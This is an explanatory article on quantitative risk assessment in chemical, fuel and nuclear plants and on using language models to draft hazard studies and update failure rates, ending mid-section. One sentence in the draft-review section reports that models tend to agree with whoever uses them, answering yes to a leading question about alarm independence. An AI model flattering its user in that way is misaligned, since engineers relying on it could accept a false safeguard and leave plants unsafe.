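# Machine learning in the risk assessment of hazardous industries

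## How industrial plants assess risk and where learned models enter

Risk assessment in the hazardous industries means working out how a plant could cause a serious accident, how often that might happen and how much harm it would do. Companies that run chemical plants, refineries, fuel depots, offshore installations and nuclear power stations all do it. The law generally makes the company running the plant, known as the duty holder, responsible for controlling the risk and for satisfying a regulator that it has done so. Engineers have long done this work with meetings, diagrams, tables of failure rates and physical calculations. Some now also use learned models, which are computer models whose behaviour comes from fitting them to data rather than from rules or equations that somebody wrote. Examples include a small network trained on a pump's vibration readings and a language model, which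 reads and writes text and often handles images such as plant diagrams. Engineers and regulators disagree about how far to rely on learned models, and the disagreement is hard to follow without knowing how an assessment works.

### Three questions

Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, reduced a risk analysis to three questions: what can happen, how likely it is, and how bad the consequences would be. The answers make a list with one line for each scenario. If *s* is the scenario, *p* its probability and *x* the damage, the risk is the whole list:

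R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, i = 1, 2, …, N

Kaplan and Garrick disliked the shorthand "probability times consequence". Multiplying the two gives the same result for an accident that kills one person every year as for one that kills a thousand people every thousand years, and few people would regard those as the same problem. Kaplan and Garrick kept the list of accident scenarios and drew it as a curve showing the chance of exceeding each level of damage.

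A hazard, in their usage, is a source of danger, while risk also takes account of the safeguards. The ocean is a hazard, and crossing it is a great risk in a rowboat but a small one in a liner. They also distinguished frequency, which comes from counting repeated trials, from probability, which expresses how confident a person is, given what that person knows. Engineers can count pump failures, but for accidents that have never happened they have only probability in this sense.

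The list always omits some scenarios. Critics of early nuclear studies said they worried less about the listed scenarios than about the ones nobody had thought of. Kaplan and Garrick responded by adding an entry, N+1, called "other". Analysts would argue for its probability from evidence, as they do for the rest of the list, starting with the fact that nothing in that category has happened yet. This makes the list logically complete, but engineers cannot design a safeguard against a scenario until someone identifies it.

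### Finding the scenarios

A hazard study is a structured search for what could go wrong. The process industries mostly use HAZOP, the hazard and operability study, which the British chemical company ICI devised in the 1960s. According to ASEMS's *HAZOP*, a UK Ministry of Defence guidance page, ICI had reviewed how its staff examined plant designs and concluded that the quality of these examinations depended too heavily on who was in the team.

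The method spread after the explosion at the Nypro works at Flixborough, in North Lincolnshire, on 1 June 1974. *Flixborough (Nypro UK) Explosion 1st June 1974*, a summary by Britain's Health and Safety Executive, reports that 28 workers were killed and 36 injured on the site. Two months earlier the company had found a crack in one of six reactors in series, removed that reactor and bridged the gap with a temporary pipe. Turney's *Flixborough 50 Years On* describes how staff drew the pipe in chalk on the workshop floor, made it in about 30 hours and rested it on scaffolding. The site's mechanical engineer had left, and nobody calculated the forces on the assembly. Later calculations showed that its bellows would probably fail at 10.3 to 10.4 bar, below the 11 bar at which the pressure relief valve was set to open.

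A HAZOP team divides the plant into sections called nodes. At each node it combines guide words such as "no", "more" and "reverse" with quantities such as flow, pressure and temperature, and asks what could cause each deviation. ASEMS works through a ship taking on fuel oil from a tanker by pump and hose. Here is one row of the worksheet:

| Deviation | Cause | Consequence | Safeguards | Recommendation |
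|---|---|---|---|---|
| No flow | Manual valve on the pump outlet is closed | Pump runs against a closed line, overheats and may leak | Operator's training; local stop button; valve normally stays open | Write a checklist that includes valve positions |

The team next considers a blocked line or filter as a cause of "no flow", and makes no new recommendation because it judges the delivered fuel to be clean. That judgement is specific to this fuel and supplier, and a reader of the finished table cannot check it. The row also contains no numbers. Elhosary and Moselhi (2024), in *Automation for HAZOP study*, list the method's familiar weaknesses: it takes a lot of expert time, relies on designers to find fault with their own designs, and looks at single events more than at combinations.

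Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) starts from the hardware. For each component, the analyst lists the ways it can fail and the effects of each failure. A level gauge can read too high, read too low or freeze, and each of these gets its own line.

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) examines how a system is controlled. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2020) describes four steps: define the losses to prevent, diagram who or what controls what, identify the control actions that could be unsafe, and work out how each could come about. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA)* (Thomas, 2013) lists four ways a control action can be unsafe: it is absent when needed, present when harmful, wrongly timed or ordered, or stopped too soon or applied too long. For example, the command to close the inlet valve on a fuel tank may never come; it may come while a ship is pumping at full rate and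 send a pressure surge back down the line; it may come too late; or the valve may reopen before the pumps have stopped.

STPA is attractive because it can find accidents in which no part breaks. *STPA Primer* calls these component interaction accidents. Slides from INCOSE, the International Council on Systems Engineering, describe a spacecraft whose software registered a landing and shut off the descent engines 40 metres above the surface. An FMEA of the engines would have done little to reveal this problem.

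### Putting numbers on them

Quantitative risk assessment estimates the frequencies and consequences of accident scenarios. The nuclear industry calls its version probabilistic risk assessment, or PRA. Much of the arithmetic is done with two kinds of diagram, fault trees and event trees. A fault tree starts with an unwanted event and works back to the component failures that could produce it. Suppose an automatic trip consists of a level switch, a logic unit and a valve, which fail 4, 1 and 5 times, respectively, per 1,000 times they are needed. Any one failure defeats the trip. For probabilities this small, the trip's chance of failing is very nearly their sum, 1 in 100. If an accident required two such trips to fail, and their failures were independent, the probabilities would multiply to 1 in 10,000. An event tree starts with an initial failure and works forward, branching at each safeguard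 according to whether it works.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) was the first full assessment of this kind for nuclear power. Its team had to estimate the risk rather than measure it, because no core had melted in some 200 reactor-years of commercial operation. Sixty people worked on the study for three years. They estimated that a given person living near a reactor had a one in five billion chance per year of being killed by a reactor accident.

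NRC's *The Reactor Safety Study*, a short history by the agency's historian Thomas Wellock, describes how an outside review praised the original study's method but called some of its calculations "indefensible", and how the Commission disavowed the executive summary. The accident at Three Mile Island happened two months later. The study had already identified small coolant leaks and operator error as significant routes to a meltdown, and both played a part in the accident. Its trees had therefore found real weaknesses, even though its headline probability was open to serious doubt. A learned model can likewise be useful for finding weaknesses and still give poor probability estimates.

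### Layers, people and the safety case

A protection layer is an alarm, trip, relief valve or other independent measure that stops a failure from becoming an accident. Its probability of failure on demand is the chance that it does not work when needed. The British guidance *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* requires a layer to be effective, independent of the initial failure and of every other layer, and open to audit. To be effective, it must detect the danger, determine what to do and act in time. A high-level alarm therefore forms a layer only in combination with a person who responds and a valve or pump that the person can shut off. In layers of protection analysis (LOPA), analysts count these layers and multiply their failure probabilities.

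Because so many layers depend on people, analysts also need human reliability analysis, which estimates how often people get a task wrong. One technique, THERP, breaks the task into steps and takes an error rate for each from tables. Another, HEART, starts from a base rate for the type of task and raises it for conditions such as time pressure. When an error starts the accident, the analyst multiplies the error probability by the number of times a year someone does the task. An operator who lines up valves 100 times a year, and makes a mistake once in every 1,000 attempts, will send fuel to the wrong tank about once in ten years.

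The safety case uses the hazard studies and the figures as evidence to argue that the plant is safe enough to run. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) reviews the classical methods in order to apply them to AI. It argues that safety cases and risk models must be kept distinct, because a safety case argues for a conclusion and does not try to map every route to harm, and so needs to be based on a risk model.

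### One storage tank

As a tank fills with petrol, a control system monitors the level and stops the flow at the right height. If the control system fails, a high-level alarm should prompt an operator to shut the valve. If the operator misses the alarm, an automatic trip should shut it.

| Step | Value | Frequency so far |
|---|---|---|
| Level control fails | 0.1 times a year | 1 in 10 a year |
| Operator misses the alarm | 1 time in 10 | 1 in 100 a year |
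| Trip fails | 1 time in 100 | 1 in 10,000 a year: overfill |
| Spill ignites | 3 times in 10 | 3 in 100,000 a year: fire |

In the event tree, control fails on average once in ten years of operation. The operator deals with the failure nine times in ten, and the trip works in 99 of every 100 remaining cases.

The figure of 0.1 is based on a limit in *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites*. A company may not claim that an ordinary control system has fewer than one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours, or 0.088 a year. The limit holds even where the site's own records look better, unless the company designs and runs the whole system to the stricter standard for safety equipment. Analysts round the limit to 0.1 and often use that figure unchanged. *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill* (Chambers, Wilday and Turner, 2009) examined 15 LOPA studies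 that British fuel depots had submitted. The studies often used 0.1 failures a year for the gauge, and usually a 0.1 probability that the operator would fail to respond to the alarm, with no evidence from the site for either. The probability of ignition ranged from 0.03 in one study to 0.9 in another. In the tank example, those two values give fire frequencies of 3 in a million and 9 in 100,000 a year. Some of that spread may reflect real differences between sites, but only one of the 15 studies tested how much its conclusion depended on its assumptions.

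The multiplication is also valid only if the layers are independent, and at the Buncefield oil depot north of London they were not. *Buncefield*, a report by the regulators (the COMAH Competent Authority), describes how Tank 912 overflowed on 11 December 2005. At 03:05 the gauge stuck while petrol kept flowing in. The gauge's three alarms all relied on its reading, so none sounded. A separate high-level switch should have closed the valves, but it needed a padlock to hold its test lever in the working position. The installers had left the padlock off because they thought it was an anti-tamper device. By 05:37 petrol was running from the roof vents, and just after 06:00 the vapour exploded, injuring more than 40 people.

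In the tank example, if a stuck gauge also disables the alarm, the operator's 1 in 10 chance of failing to act becomes a certainty, and the overfill frequency rises tenfold to 1 in 1,000 a year. If the trip is disabled too, the frequency is 1 in 10 a year. The table would look the same in each case. Industry still makes the mistake. HSE's *Overfill of vapour recovery units* (2023) concerns a petrol spill from a unit whose overfill protection depended on the control system and failed with it.

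### Where a learned model can enter

A learned risk model is a learned model whose output someone uses to identify a hazard or estimate a risk. There are five places to use such a model in the tank example.

A learned model can help list the scenarios. The table covers one cause of overfill, a failed level control. *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* lists others, including a delivery routed to the wrong tank, a miscalculation of the space left and a change of flow elsewhere in the pipeline network. A language model given the plant diagram and the operating procedure could propose such scenarios for a HAZOP team to consider, or draft the whole worksheet. Each valid scenario it adds raises the total, and any that both it and the team miss stay in Kaplan and Garrick's "other" category.

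A model fitted to maintenance records can estimate failure rates. It could replace the borrowed figure of 0.1 with one for this make of gauge in this service, and revise that figure as new failures are recorded.

Watching for precursors produces a warning about today rather than an average over years. At Buncefield, for example, the gauge on Tank 912 had stuck intermittently since August 2005, and neither the managers nor the contractors responded effectively. A model trained on normal fillings could flag a level reading that stays constant while the flow meter shows fuel entering the tank. Simple software already does something similar, but under the British guidance it receives no credit as a protection layer, partly because it depends on the same operator who has to stop the filling.

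The physical consequences of an accident are slow to compute. How far vapour spreads, for example, depends on the wind, the ground and how the liquid breaks up as it falls. Engineers can run a detailed simulation hundreds of times and fit a learned model to the results. The model then produces a prediction in a fraction of a second, but it can be unreliable in conditions those runs did not cover. At Buncefield the cloud grew to about 360 metres across in still air, and the explosion was far more severe than anyone could reasonably have expected from the knowledge of the time.

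Finally, a learned model could estimate the operator's chance of failure, which is taken as 1 in 10, from simulator sessions or alarm logs. The estimate could account for how many other alarms were sounding and how long the shift had lasted.

### What British companies report using

Chambers, Anderson and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding How Industry Uses AI in HSE-Regulated Sectors*, collected 247 uses of AI in 14 sectors, from HSE's own staff and from an anonymous survey that ran between August and November 2024. They sorted the uses by machine into broad groups:

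| Group | Share of 247 uses |
|---|---|
| Health and safety management | 25.9% |
| Control of plant or equipment | 21.0% |
| Monitoring of workers | 16.2% |
| Maintenance | 3.6% |
| Other | 33.2% |

In a more detailed classification, the largest single use was writing health and safety documents, including risk assessments, at 25.1%. Respondents also reported using generative AI to help write or carry out HAZOPs, so learned models are already in use at the first point where they could enter the tank's risk assessment. Uses involving precursors were less common, with predictive maintenance at 3.6% and the analysis of past incidents at 3.2%. The closest use to estimating consequences was help with the calculations that define where flammable gas may be present. Neither classification has a category for estimating failure rates or human error.

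These shares are rough. The respondents were self-selected, many through LinkedIn, and Chambers and colleagues do not present them as a representative sample. Their sorting program was right about 84% of the time on the broad groups. Most of the cases came from transport, construction and manufacturing, although chemicals also featured prominently. The figures date from late 2024, which is old for such a fast-moving field. The survey does establish that companies were drafting safety documents with language models before there was much agreement on how to check the results. One respondent reported that GPT-4 wrote such documents with more than 90% accuracy. Managers at that company reviewed every document and did not use the model for high-risk operations, but the database entry for assurance is "N/A".

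The survey also includes models that control a process plant as it runs, setting its fill-level limits and watching for overpressure. In the tank example, such a model would be part of the level control in the top row, as one more thing that can fail 0.1 times a year or more, and engineers would assess it like any other controller. The subject here is the model that informs the assessment by supplying a row of the table or a number in it. Its errors cause harm less directly, when a company trusts the figure and decides it can do without a second trip. They are also much harder to notice. A controller's errors show up in the level of the tank, perhaps within hours. But if a learned risk model gives the overfill frequency as 1 in 10,000 a year and the true figure is 1 in 1,000, a tank that runs for 30 years still has a 97% chance of never overflowing.

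## The view that language models should draft hazard studies

Writing safety documents was the most common use of AI among companies in the British survey. Some engineers, researchers and software firms want language models to draft the hazard study too. A model would fill in the HAZOP worksheet before the team met, and the team would then correct the rows, debate the doubtful ones and look for what was missing. Few of these advocates propose removing the team. Liang and Sin (2026) present their drafting program in *Benchmarking Large Language Model Workflows for Efficient HAZOP Study Generation* as a way to move engineers from preparing worksheets to criticising them.

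### Why people want it

A HAZOP is slow and expensive. Vaidhyanathan, Venkatasubramanian and Dyke (1996), in *HAZOPExpert*, estimated that a typical study takes one to eight weeks and costs about $10,000 a week. They expected American industry to spend some $2 billion on hazard studies by 1997 to comply with a new federal rule. Elhosary and Moselhi (2025), in *Utilization of Artificial Intelligence in HAZOP Studies and Reports*, give the same range of durations, and longer for plants with more than 200 diagrams. Vysus Group's *Three ways AI is delivering faster, more accurate HAZOP studies* (2025) describes ten or more experts travelling to a site every week for at least six weeks.

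People also do this work unevenly. The questions are much the same at every node, and Vysus Group, which sells HAZOP software, blames fatigue, bias and differences in experience for what teams miss. According to *HAZOP Automation/Augmentation with AI*, a set of slides from Purdue University, teams often overlook important scenarios, and they underestimate risks because they do not follow the consequences far enough. The US Chemical Safety Board, according to the same slides, routinely finds an inadequate study among the root causes of accidents.

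Experienced staff are retiring, which *Evaluation of AI-assisted HAZOP Software Tools* (Elhosary, Moselhi and Bucur, 2024) gives as one reason companies want software that shows past studies to newer engineers. A language model can also go through all of an industry's accident reports. A researcher interviewed in ASME's *Lessons from the Past* about a project on aviation and railways describes industries that write thousands of narrative reports a year and leave much of the content unused because it is so hard to analyse systematically.

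How much a better draft could improve safety depends on why accidents happen. Taylor (2025), in *Using Accident Anatomy Analysis and Small Language Models*, reviewed 36 years of risk analyses at 105 process plants. The plants had 82 major accidents, which killed 168 people. Analysts had predicted half of the accidents. A more complete hazard study could have helped prevent only the other half, unless the time saved on drafting had gone into acting on the recommendations.

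### The rule-based programs

Techniques for automating HAZOP date back to the 1970s, but Taylor found in *Automated HAZOP revisited* that they had still not replaced manual studies.

HAZOPExpert, from Purdue University, was one of the more capable programs. Its developers separated general knowledge about equipment from facts about a particular plant. For each of 15 kinds of unit, such as a pump or a tank, they drew a signed directed graph, a network in which each point is a quantity and each arrow shows whether a rise in one quantity raises or lowers another. In a tank, a plus arrow would run from inlet flow to level and a minus arrow from outlet flow to level. The developers attached known causes and consequences to the points. A user supplied the plant's diagram and the properties of its materials. The program joined the graphs and traced each deviation upstream to its causes and downstream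 to its consequences.

Vaidhyanathan and colleagues tested HAZOPExpert on a refinery unit that strips ammonia and hydrogen sulphide from water. The program could work through 734 deviations in about an hour. A human team had divided the same plant into 12 nodes, considered 135 deviations and recorded 32 causes and 32 consequences. HAZOPExpert found all of those causes and consequences. It also found many more, mainly because it reasoned without numbers. A team drops a consequence when it knows that the pressure cannot rise high enough to matter, whereas HAZOPExpert assumed the worst. The program could not handle the guide word "reverse", because it traced causes only upstream, or "other than", which covers maintenance, start-up and shutdown.

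That result came from one plant, and *Trial of the "HAZID" Tool for Computer-Based HAZOP Emulation* (McCoy and Chung, 2001) reports a weaker one for a similar European program. On plants that its developers had not used to build it, HAZID found 33% to 60% of the scenarios that the human teams had found. It was poor at recognising what alarms and trips do, and its library had no model for a vessel with an unusual number of connections. McCoy and Chung also thought that no company would retype its plant data by hand to use such a tool.

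Language models seem to remove the obstacle of hand-encoding. They have broad but unreliable knowledge of pumps and valves, and they can process procedures and descriptions that engineers wrote for each other. However, AIChE's *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Process Safety Studies* recommends rule-based software as the first step, because most plant data lack the labels needed to train a model.

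### From the diagram to a draft row

A full drafting pipeline has about seven steps, and an error in an early step can affect all the later ones, as in the storage tank example.

The program starts by reading the piping and instrumentation diagram, the drawing that shows every vessel, pipe, valve and instrument. *Talking like Piping and Instrumentation Diagrams (P&IDs)* (Alimin, Schulze Balhorn and colleagues, 2025) describes how to convert diagrams in a standard data format called DEXPI into a graph of connected items, which a language model can search to answer questions. Many plants have only scanned drawings, so software must recognise the symbols first. Language models now accept images, but the drawings of a real plant can be large and complicated. The plant on which McCoy and Chung tried HAZID had 558 items on seven sheets, with many lines running from one sheet to another. On the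 tank's diagram, the program might miss the thin signal line that connects the alarm to the level gauge, and the alarm would then look independent of the gauge. Even a perfect reading describes only the plant as drawn, so it would not have revealed the missing padlock at Buncefield.

Next the program splits the diagram into nodes. In the webinar *The Role of AI in Modern Process Safety*, Abdolhamidzadeh, a process safety engineer, gives a model explicit rules for this. The model should centre each node on a major piece of equipment, group lines that share a purpose and operating conditions, put boundaries where a valve changes the pressure or temperature sharply, and stop if it cannot read the drawing. The boundaries determine what the model considers together. If the tank's node ends at the inlet valve, the model's analysis of the tank leaves out changes of flow elsewhere in the pipeline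 network.

Generating deviations is the easy part, since ordinary code can combine the guide words with flow, level, pressure and temperature. For the tank, one result is "more level". Keeping every combination would give the team too many rows to review, but trimming the list is risky because a program that drops "other than" loses the maintenance errors.

The language model then proposes causes, consequences and safeguards. Developers get better results from a chain of small requests than from one large one. Fulford, Wilkinson and colleagues (2025), in *AI-assisted HAZOP*, applied multi-step prompting of this kind to a portable water plant and had system experts review the output. For the tank, a model might produce this:

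| Deviation | Causes | Consequence | Safeguards | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More level | Gauge sticks during filling; delivery goes to the wrong tank | Petrol overflows, forms a vapour cloud and may explode | High-level alarm with operator response; automatic trip | Test the trip every year |

Every entry is plausible, but the row lists the same safeguards for both causes. If the alarm takes its reading from the gauge, it protects against the misdirected delivery but not against the stuck gauge, and the row doesn't show this difference. Cruder errors appear in the Purdue University slides, where a sample question about low pressure in a separator has three suggested safeguards that all protect against high level. The third also repeats the first.

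A search for similar incidents could catch the mistake in the tank's row. The program converts each past report into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then finds the reports whose numbers are closest to the new scenario's. A report on Buncefield would prompt the team to ask whether the alarm shares the gauge. The search can also return accidents that sound similar but have different mechanisms. Without a search, a model may invent an incident, which Elhosary and colleagues list among the known faults of such tools.

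The next step is ranking, which places each row on a matrix of severity and likelihood. If the draft wrongly counts the alarm as independent, an overfill looks ten times rarer than it is, so one missed signal line could push the row below the company's threshold for action. The arithmetic is less of a worry. Abdolhamidzadeh asked OpenAI's o3 model how fast methane would escape through a one-inch hole, and it gave 1.27 kilograms a second, the same as a hand calculation. A standard commercial program gave 1.12.

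Finally, people review the draft. Fraunhofer IKS, a German research institute, argues against simply asking a model to list hazards, because engineers cannot easily trace the output back to its inputs or review it systematically. It instead puts checkpoints inside the workflow. An engineer who checks the diagram reading can restore the missing signal line before the omission leads to a false safeguard three steps later. Abdolhamidzadeh adds that models tend to agree with whoever is using them, so a reviewer who asks "the alarm is independent, isn't it?" may get a yes. It takes experiments to determine whether reviewers catch errors in practice.

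### STPA, fault trees and human error

STPA suits this kind of drafting because much of it is filling in a pattern. In *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*, Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025) note that a small system with 20 control actions can yield 80 unsafe control actions and 320 loss scenarios, which are accounts of how each danger could arise. In their method, people define the losses and hazards and draw the control diagram. GPT-4o then receives the diagram as an image and drafts the rest.

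They tested it on an aircraft braking system from the public STPA handbook. Reviewers rated 39 of 50 unsafe control actions correct and useful, 6 correct but useless and 5 wrong. They also rated 49 of 50 loss scenarios correct and useful, but that result is hard to trust. The prompt had included hazards from other examples in the handbook, and 22 of the scenarios were about those hazards. The reviewers passed all 22, including one about a satellite that fails to collect scientific data, which is of no use in assessing aircraft brakes. Raeisdanaei and colleagues also acknowledge that the handbook may have been in the model's training data. Two of the earlier studies they cite found that about half of the output or less was correct. In *Large language models powered system safety assessment*, Kaya, Bovell and Sujan (2025) had ChatGPT and Gemini carry out an STPA alone, and both produced weak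 analyses.

Fault trees leave less room for error, because a single wrong connection changes the answer. With the pair of independent trips, the accident happens only if both fail. If a model draws the tree so that either failure is enough, the calculated probability rises from 1 in 10,000 to about 2 in 100. *JFTA-Bench* (2026) tests a related skill, following an existing tree to track down a fault. It uses 126 trees, with an average of 140 nodes each, rewritten as structured text. In March 2026, DeepSeek-V3.2, the best of the open models, succeeded 41.4% of the time. Newer models may do much better, but drawing a correct tree from a plant's documents is probably no easier than following one.

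Marandi, Hu and Modarres (2026), in *Constructing Dynamic Master Logic Models as Knowledge Graphs for Complex System Diagnostics*, build a different kind of diagram, which starts from what a system has to achieve and works down to the functions and components that each goal depends on, so nobody has to list the failures in advance. They applied it to the emergency coolant injection system of a decommissioned reactor. For each layer, the program retrieves the relevant passages of the plant's documents and a language model extracts the next set of dependencies. Ordinary code then traces how a failed component affects the goals, and the language model only interprets the user's questions. This keeps the model's fabrications out of the reasoning, although the diagram may still contain some. Marandi and colleagues warn that a missing dependency will lead to wrong conclusions and that experts must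 validate the result.

Language models could also help with human reliability analysis. *KRAIL* (2024) combines a language model with data from IDHEAS, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's method for analysing human error, to estimate basic error probabilities. A similar tool could produce a draft estimate for the tank's operator to replace the borrowed figure of 1 in 10.

### Searching past events at the US Department of Energy

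*HARNESS* (Das, Wiggins and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of the same name for people who plan hazardous work at US Department of Energy laboratories. The system was loaded with 65,107 safety documents from 1990 to 2024. When a planner submits a work plan, it retrieves similar events, lists possible failures with their causes and effects, compares the hazards with the controls in the plan and writes a report, which experts can then correct.

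The retrieval works fairly well. Across five test plans, about 4.6 of the top five documents were relevant on average. A search using only the work plan's title did almost as well, at 4.4. A planner who read only the top five would see about a quarter of the relevant documents that the researchers identified.

There is less evidence about the quality of the finished reports. Das and colleagues had GPT-4 grade 20 of them against the corresponding work plans. The reports scored 5 out of 5 for accuracy but 3 for completeness and 3 for specificity, and Das and colleagues concluded that they missed some facility-specific hazards, which a planner is least likely to find in a general checklist. In a separate test, the best version of the search component led to correct answers on 75% of questions about incident documents, which suggests that the perfect accuracy score is too high. Das and colleagues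 leave measuring agreement with experts and time saved to future work.

### What companies could buy

Elhosary and colleagues reviewed 18 HAZOP software tools in 2024 through demonstrations, trials and conversations with the makers. Ten supplied templates for recording a study. Six also supplied libraries of guide words, causes and consequences for users to choose from. Only two used AI, and one of those, HAZOP.AI, was a language model. The other, HAZOP Assistant from Kairos Technology and Vysus Group, applies rules and equipment models much as HAZOPExpert did, and does not learn from data. It started at $5,000 a month, while one of the library tools cost about $1,700 a year. The reviewers say the AI tools save a lot of time, but they give no timings and list time-consuming workshops among HAZOP Assistant's drawbacks. They did not count the hazards that any tool found.

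Salus Technical, a consultancy in Aberdeen, built HAZOP.AI in five days. Jamieson's *AI's Journey to Becoming the Best Process Safety Engineer in the Room* gives the founder's account. A user typed in a node's equipment, chemicals and operating conditions, and the tool returned past incidents, questions for the meeting and a partly completed worksheet. More than 70 companies booked demonstrations and over 150 signed up for a free trial.

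The trial users liked the idea but called typing the biggest obstacle to using the tool. Retyping the plant's data, which McCoy and Chung had ruled out in 2001, was still the problem. Jamieson found that better prompts greatly improved the results during the week, but they always contained some invented details, such as a failure that could not happen. Many users wanted evidence from a range of applications before they would rely on the tool. Elhosary and colleagues report that accuracy fell when users moved away from the supplied examples, and that Salus halted development.

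### Hours saved and hazards found

Supporters of using language models to draft hazard studies claim that it saves time and that it finds more hazards, but they often don't distinguish between the two claims. *Improving HAZOP Quality and Decreasing Time Using Large Language Models*, from the vendor Kenexis, promotes a method in which a language model turns a meeting transcript into the worksheet.

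| Source | Sells a tool? | Time | Hazards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vysus Group | Yes | Up to 35% less for a medium-sized unit | "More accurate", with no figures |
| Kenexis | Yes | Over 50% less | Report as good or better |
| Jamieson | Offered a free trial | No figure | Some invention always remained |
| Liang and Sin | No | About 200 rows in 20 minutes | No direct industrial validation |
| Das and colleagues | No | Not yet measured | Completeness 3 out of 5, graded by GPT-4 |

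None of these figures measures how long a team takes to complete a study from a language model's draft. Vysus Group's 35% figure comes from a rule-based program. In the Kenexis method, people find the hazards and the model records what they say, which is useful and much less risky than having it draft the study. Liang and Sin timed the draft but not the review. If a team spent three minutes on each of those 200 rows, the review would take ten hours.

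Like the sellers, Alhadiyah, who works for Petrochemical Industries Co. in Kuwait, expects AI to save time and identify hazards more accurately. But the evidence that AI drafts find more hazards is weak. In *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?*, Lee and colleagues (2026) judged only 19% to 37% of generated scenarios valid.

A draft can still be useful despite a low score like that. If a company runs its usual HAZOP and treats the model's rows as an extra list, any valid new rows improve the study, but checking the list makes it take longer. If the company shortens its workshops because it has a draft, it saves weeks of expert time but relies on the model to find the hazards the team no longer looks for.

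## The view that risk figures should update continuously from plant data

A hazard study describes a plant as it was when the team met, whether people or a language model wrote the first draft. Some engineers and researchers consider this a bigger weakness than the time a study takes. They favour dynamic risk assessment, in which software recalculates the risk as new plant data arrive.

### How a plant drifts away from its study

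British offshore operators must review their safety cases at least every five years, and sooner if something important changes. Stanley (2026), in *Safety Case Management in the United Kingdom Offshore Industry*, calls these reviews "snap shots in time". Stanley works for Shell but presents the paper as personal research. Between reviews, an independent inspector checks the equipment that prevents or limits major accidents. Stanley estimates that a typical installation has roughly 9,000 such items, and an inspector often needs a helicopter seat and several nights' accommodation to see them. A valve can pass its check and seize the following week. The risk calculation also takes little account of ageing. Analysts usually count the vessels, valves and flanges in each section and multiply by industry-wide leak rates, so a corroded flange adds as much to the estimated leak rate as a new one.

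The literature review *Digital Twins and Artificial Intelligence for HAZOP Enhancement in Process Safety* (2026) cites the March 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery as an example of the same problem. Staff overfilled a tower during start-up, and the explosion killed 15 workers and injured more than 180. Working practices had drifted for years, and the company had not adequately reassessed the hazards. Likewise, a borrowed figure of 0.1 failures a year does not reflect that a particular gauge keeps sticking, as Buncefield's did.

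Skipped maintenance can change a plant's risk without changing the risk study. A fault in an automatic trip often stays hidden until someone tests the trip. The trip's probability of failure on demand therefore depends on how often hidden faults develop and how long they go unnoticed, as *New method for updating failure rates and proof test intervals*, from the Norwegian research institute SINTEF, explains. For a single device, engineers usually estimate this probability as half the product of the fault rate and the test interval. Suppose the storage tank's trip develops a hidden fault 0.02 times a year. If the maintenance staff test it every year, it fails on average 1 time in 100 when needed. If they test it every two years, it fails 1 time in 50, and the frequency of a fire doubles from 3 to 6 in 100,000 a year.

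If a plant missed a test, its maintenance database would show it. Advocates of dynamic risk assessment want the plant's risk figure updated from that record the same day.

### Updating the tank's failure rate

The simplest learned risk model has one fitted number. Take the rate at which the tank's level control fails, λ. Bayesian updating begins with a prior, which gives a weight to each plausible value of λ, and uses the plant's records to revise those weights. Analysts often choose a gamma distribution for the prior. It has two settings, a shape α and a rate β:

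Before the records: λ ~ Gamma(α, β), with mean α/β

After n failures in t years: λ ~ Gamma(α + n, β + t), with mean (α + n)/(β + t)

The gamma curve is proportional to λ^(α−1) · e^(−βλ). If failures arrive independently at a constant average rate, the Poisson formula makes the probability of n failures in t years proportional to λ^n · e^(−λt). Multiplying the two gives another gamma curve, with α + n in place of α and β + t in place of β, so the update needs only two additions. The prior therefore works as if someone had already watched the tank for β years and seen α failures.

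A prior with shape 1 and rate 10 years has a mean of 0.1 failures a year, the figure in the tank example. Suppose the control system then fails three times in five years. The shape becomes 4 and the rate 15, so the mean rises to 0.27, and the fire frequency from 3 to 8 in 100,000 a year. Other records and priors would give other answers:

| Prior and records | Mean failures a year | Fires in 100,000 years |
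|---|---|---|
| Prior worth 10 years, no records yet | 0.10 | 3 |
| Same prior, no failures in 5 years | 0.07 | 2 |
| Same prior, 3 failures in 5 years | 0.27 | 8 |
| Same prior, 3 failures in the last year, older records discarded | 0.36 | 11 |
| Prior worth 100 years, 3 failures in 5 years | 0.12 | 4 |

Nuclear analysts have updated risk figures from plant data for decades, and Atwood, LaChance and colleagues (2003) wrote the *Handbook of Parameter Estimation for Probabilistic Risk Assessment* for them. An NRC training course applies the method to the loss of a nuclear station's outside power supply. The industry-wide prior has shape 1.58 and rate 43.96 years, which gives a mean of 0.036 events a year. Observing one event in 9.2 years raises the mean to 0.049.

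The process industries have similar methods for safety equipment. Slides by Lundteigen (2009) compare two ways to estimate the equipment's failure rate. An estimate from the plant's own records requires at least two failures, while a Bayesian update works with any number, including none. Engineers can then test the equipment more or less often to suit the new rate. SINTEF's *Guideline for follow-up of Safety Instrumented Systems (SIS) in the operating phase* (2023) gives methods for updating the rate and for changing how often the equipment is tested.

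The tank's new figure of 8 assumes that the failure rate stayed constant for five years, even though advocates of continuous updating mainly argue that plants age. If all three failures came in the last year, the older records lower the estimate, as the fourth row of the table shows. The figure also assumes that staff recorded every failure and classified each one as a failure of the level control. The analyst must also decide how much weight to give the prior. Priors equivalent to 10 and 100 years of data both start from 0.1, but the same three failures change the second much less.

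The calculation also uses the same failure probabilities for the operator and the trip as before. Three failures in five years may be a sign of poor maintenance, in which case the trip has probably deteriorated too. Even if all the assumptions hold, a 90% range for the failure rate is 0.09 to 0.52 a year, which gives a fire frequency of about 3 to 16 in 100,000 a year.

Updating can also lower a figure. After five years without a failure, the tank's owner could argue for 0.07 failures a year. The British limit for ordinary control systems rules this out, so a fuel depot in Britain may use its data to raise the figure but not to lower it below the limit.

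### Maintenance records in a bow-tie

Stanley wants to apply such updates to a whole offshore installation, using a bow-tie diagram. A dangerous event, such as a leak, is at the centre, with its possible causes on the left and its possible consequences on the right. The protection layers, which bow-tie users call barriers, sit on the lines between them. Most bow-ties are pictures without numbers. Stanley's version has a small bow-tie for each major piece of equipment, connected to the maintenance database.

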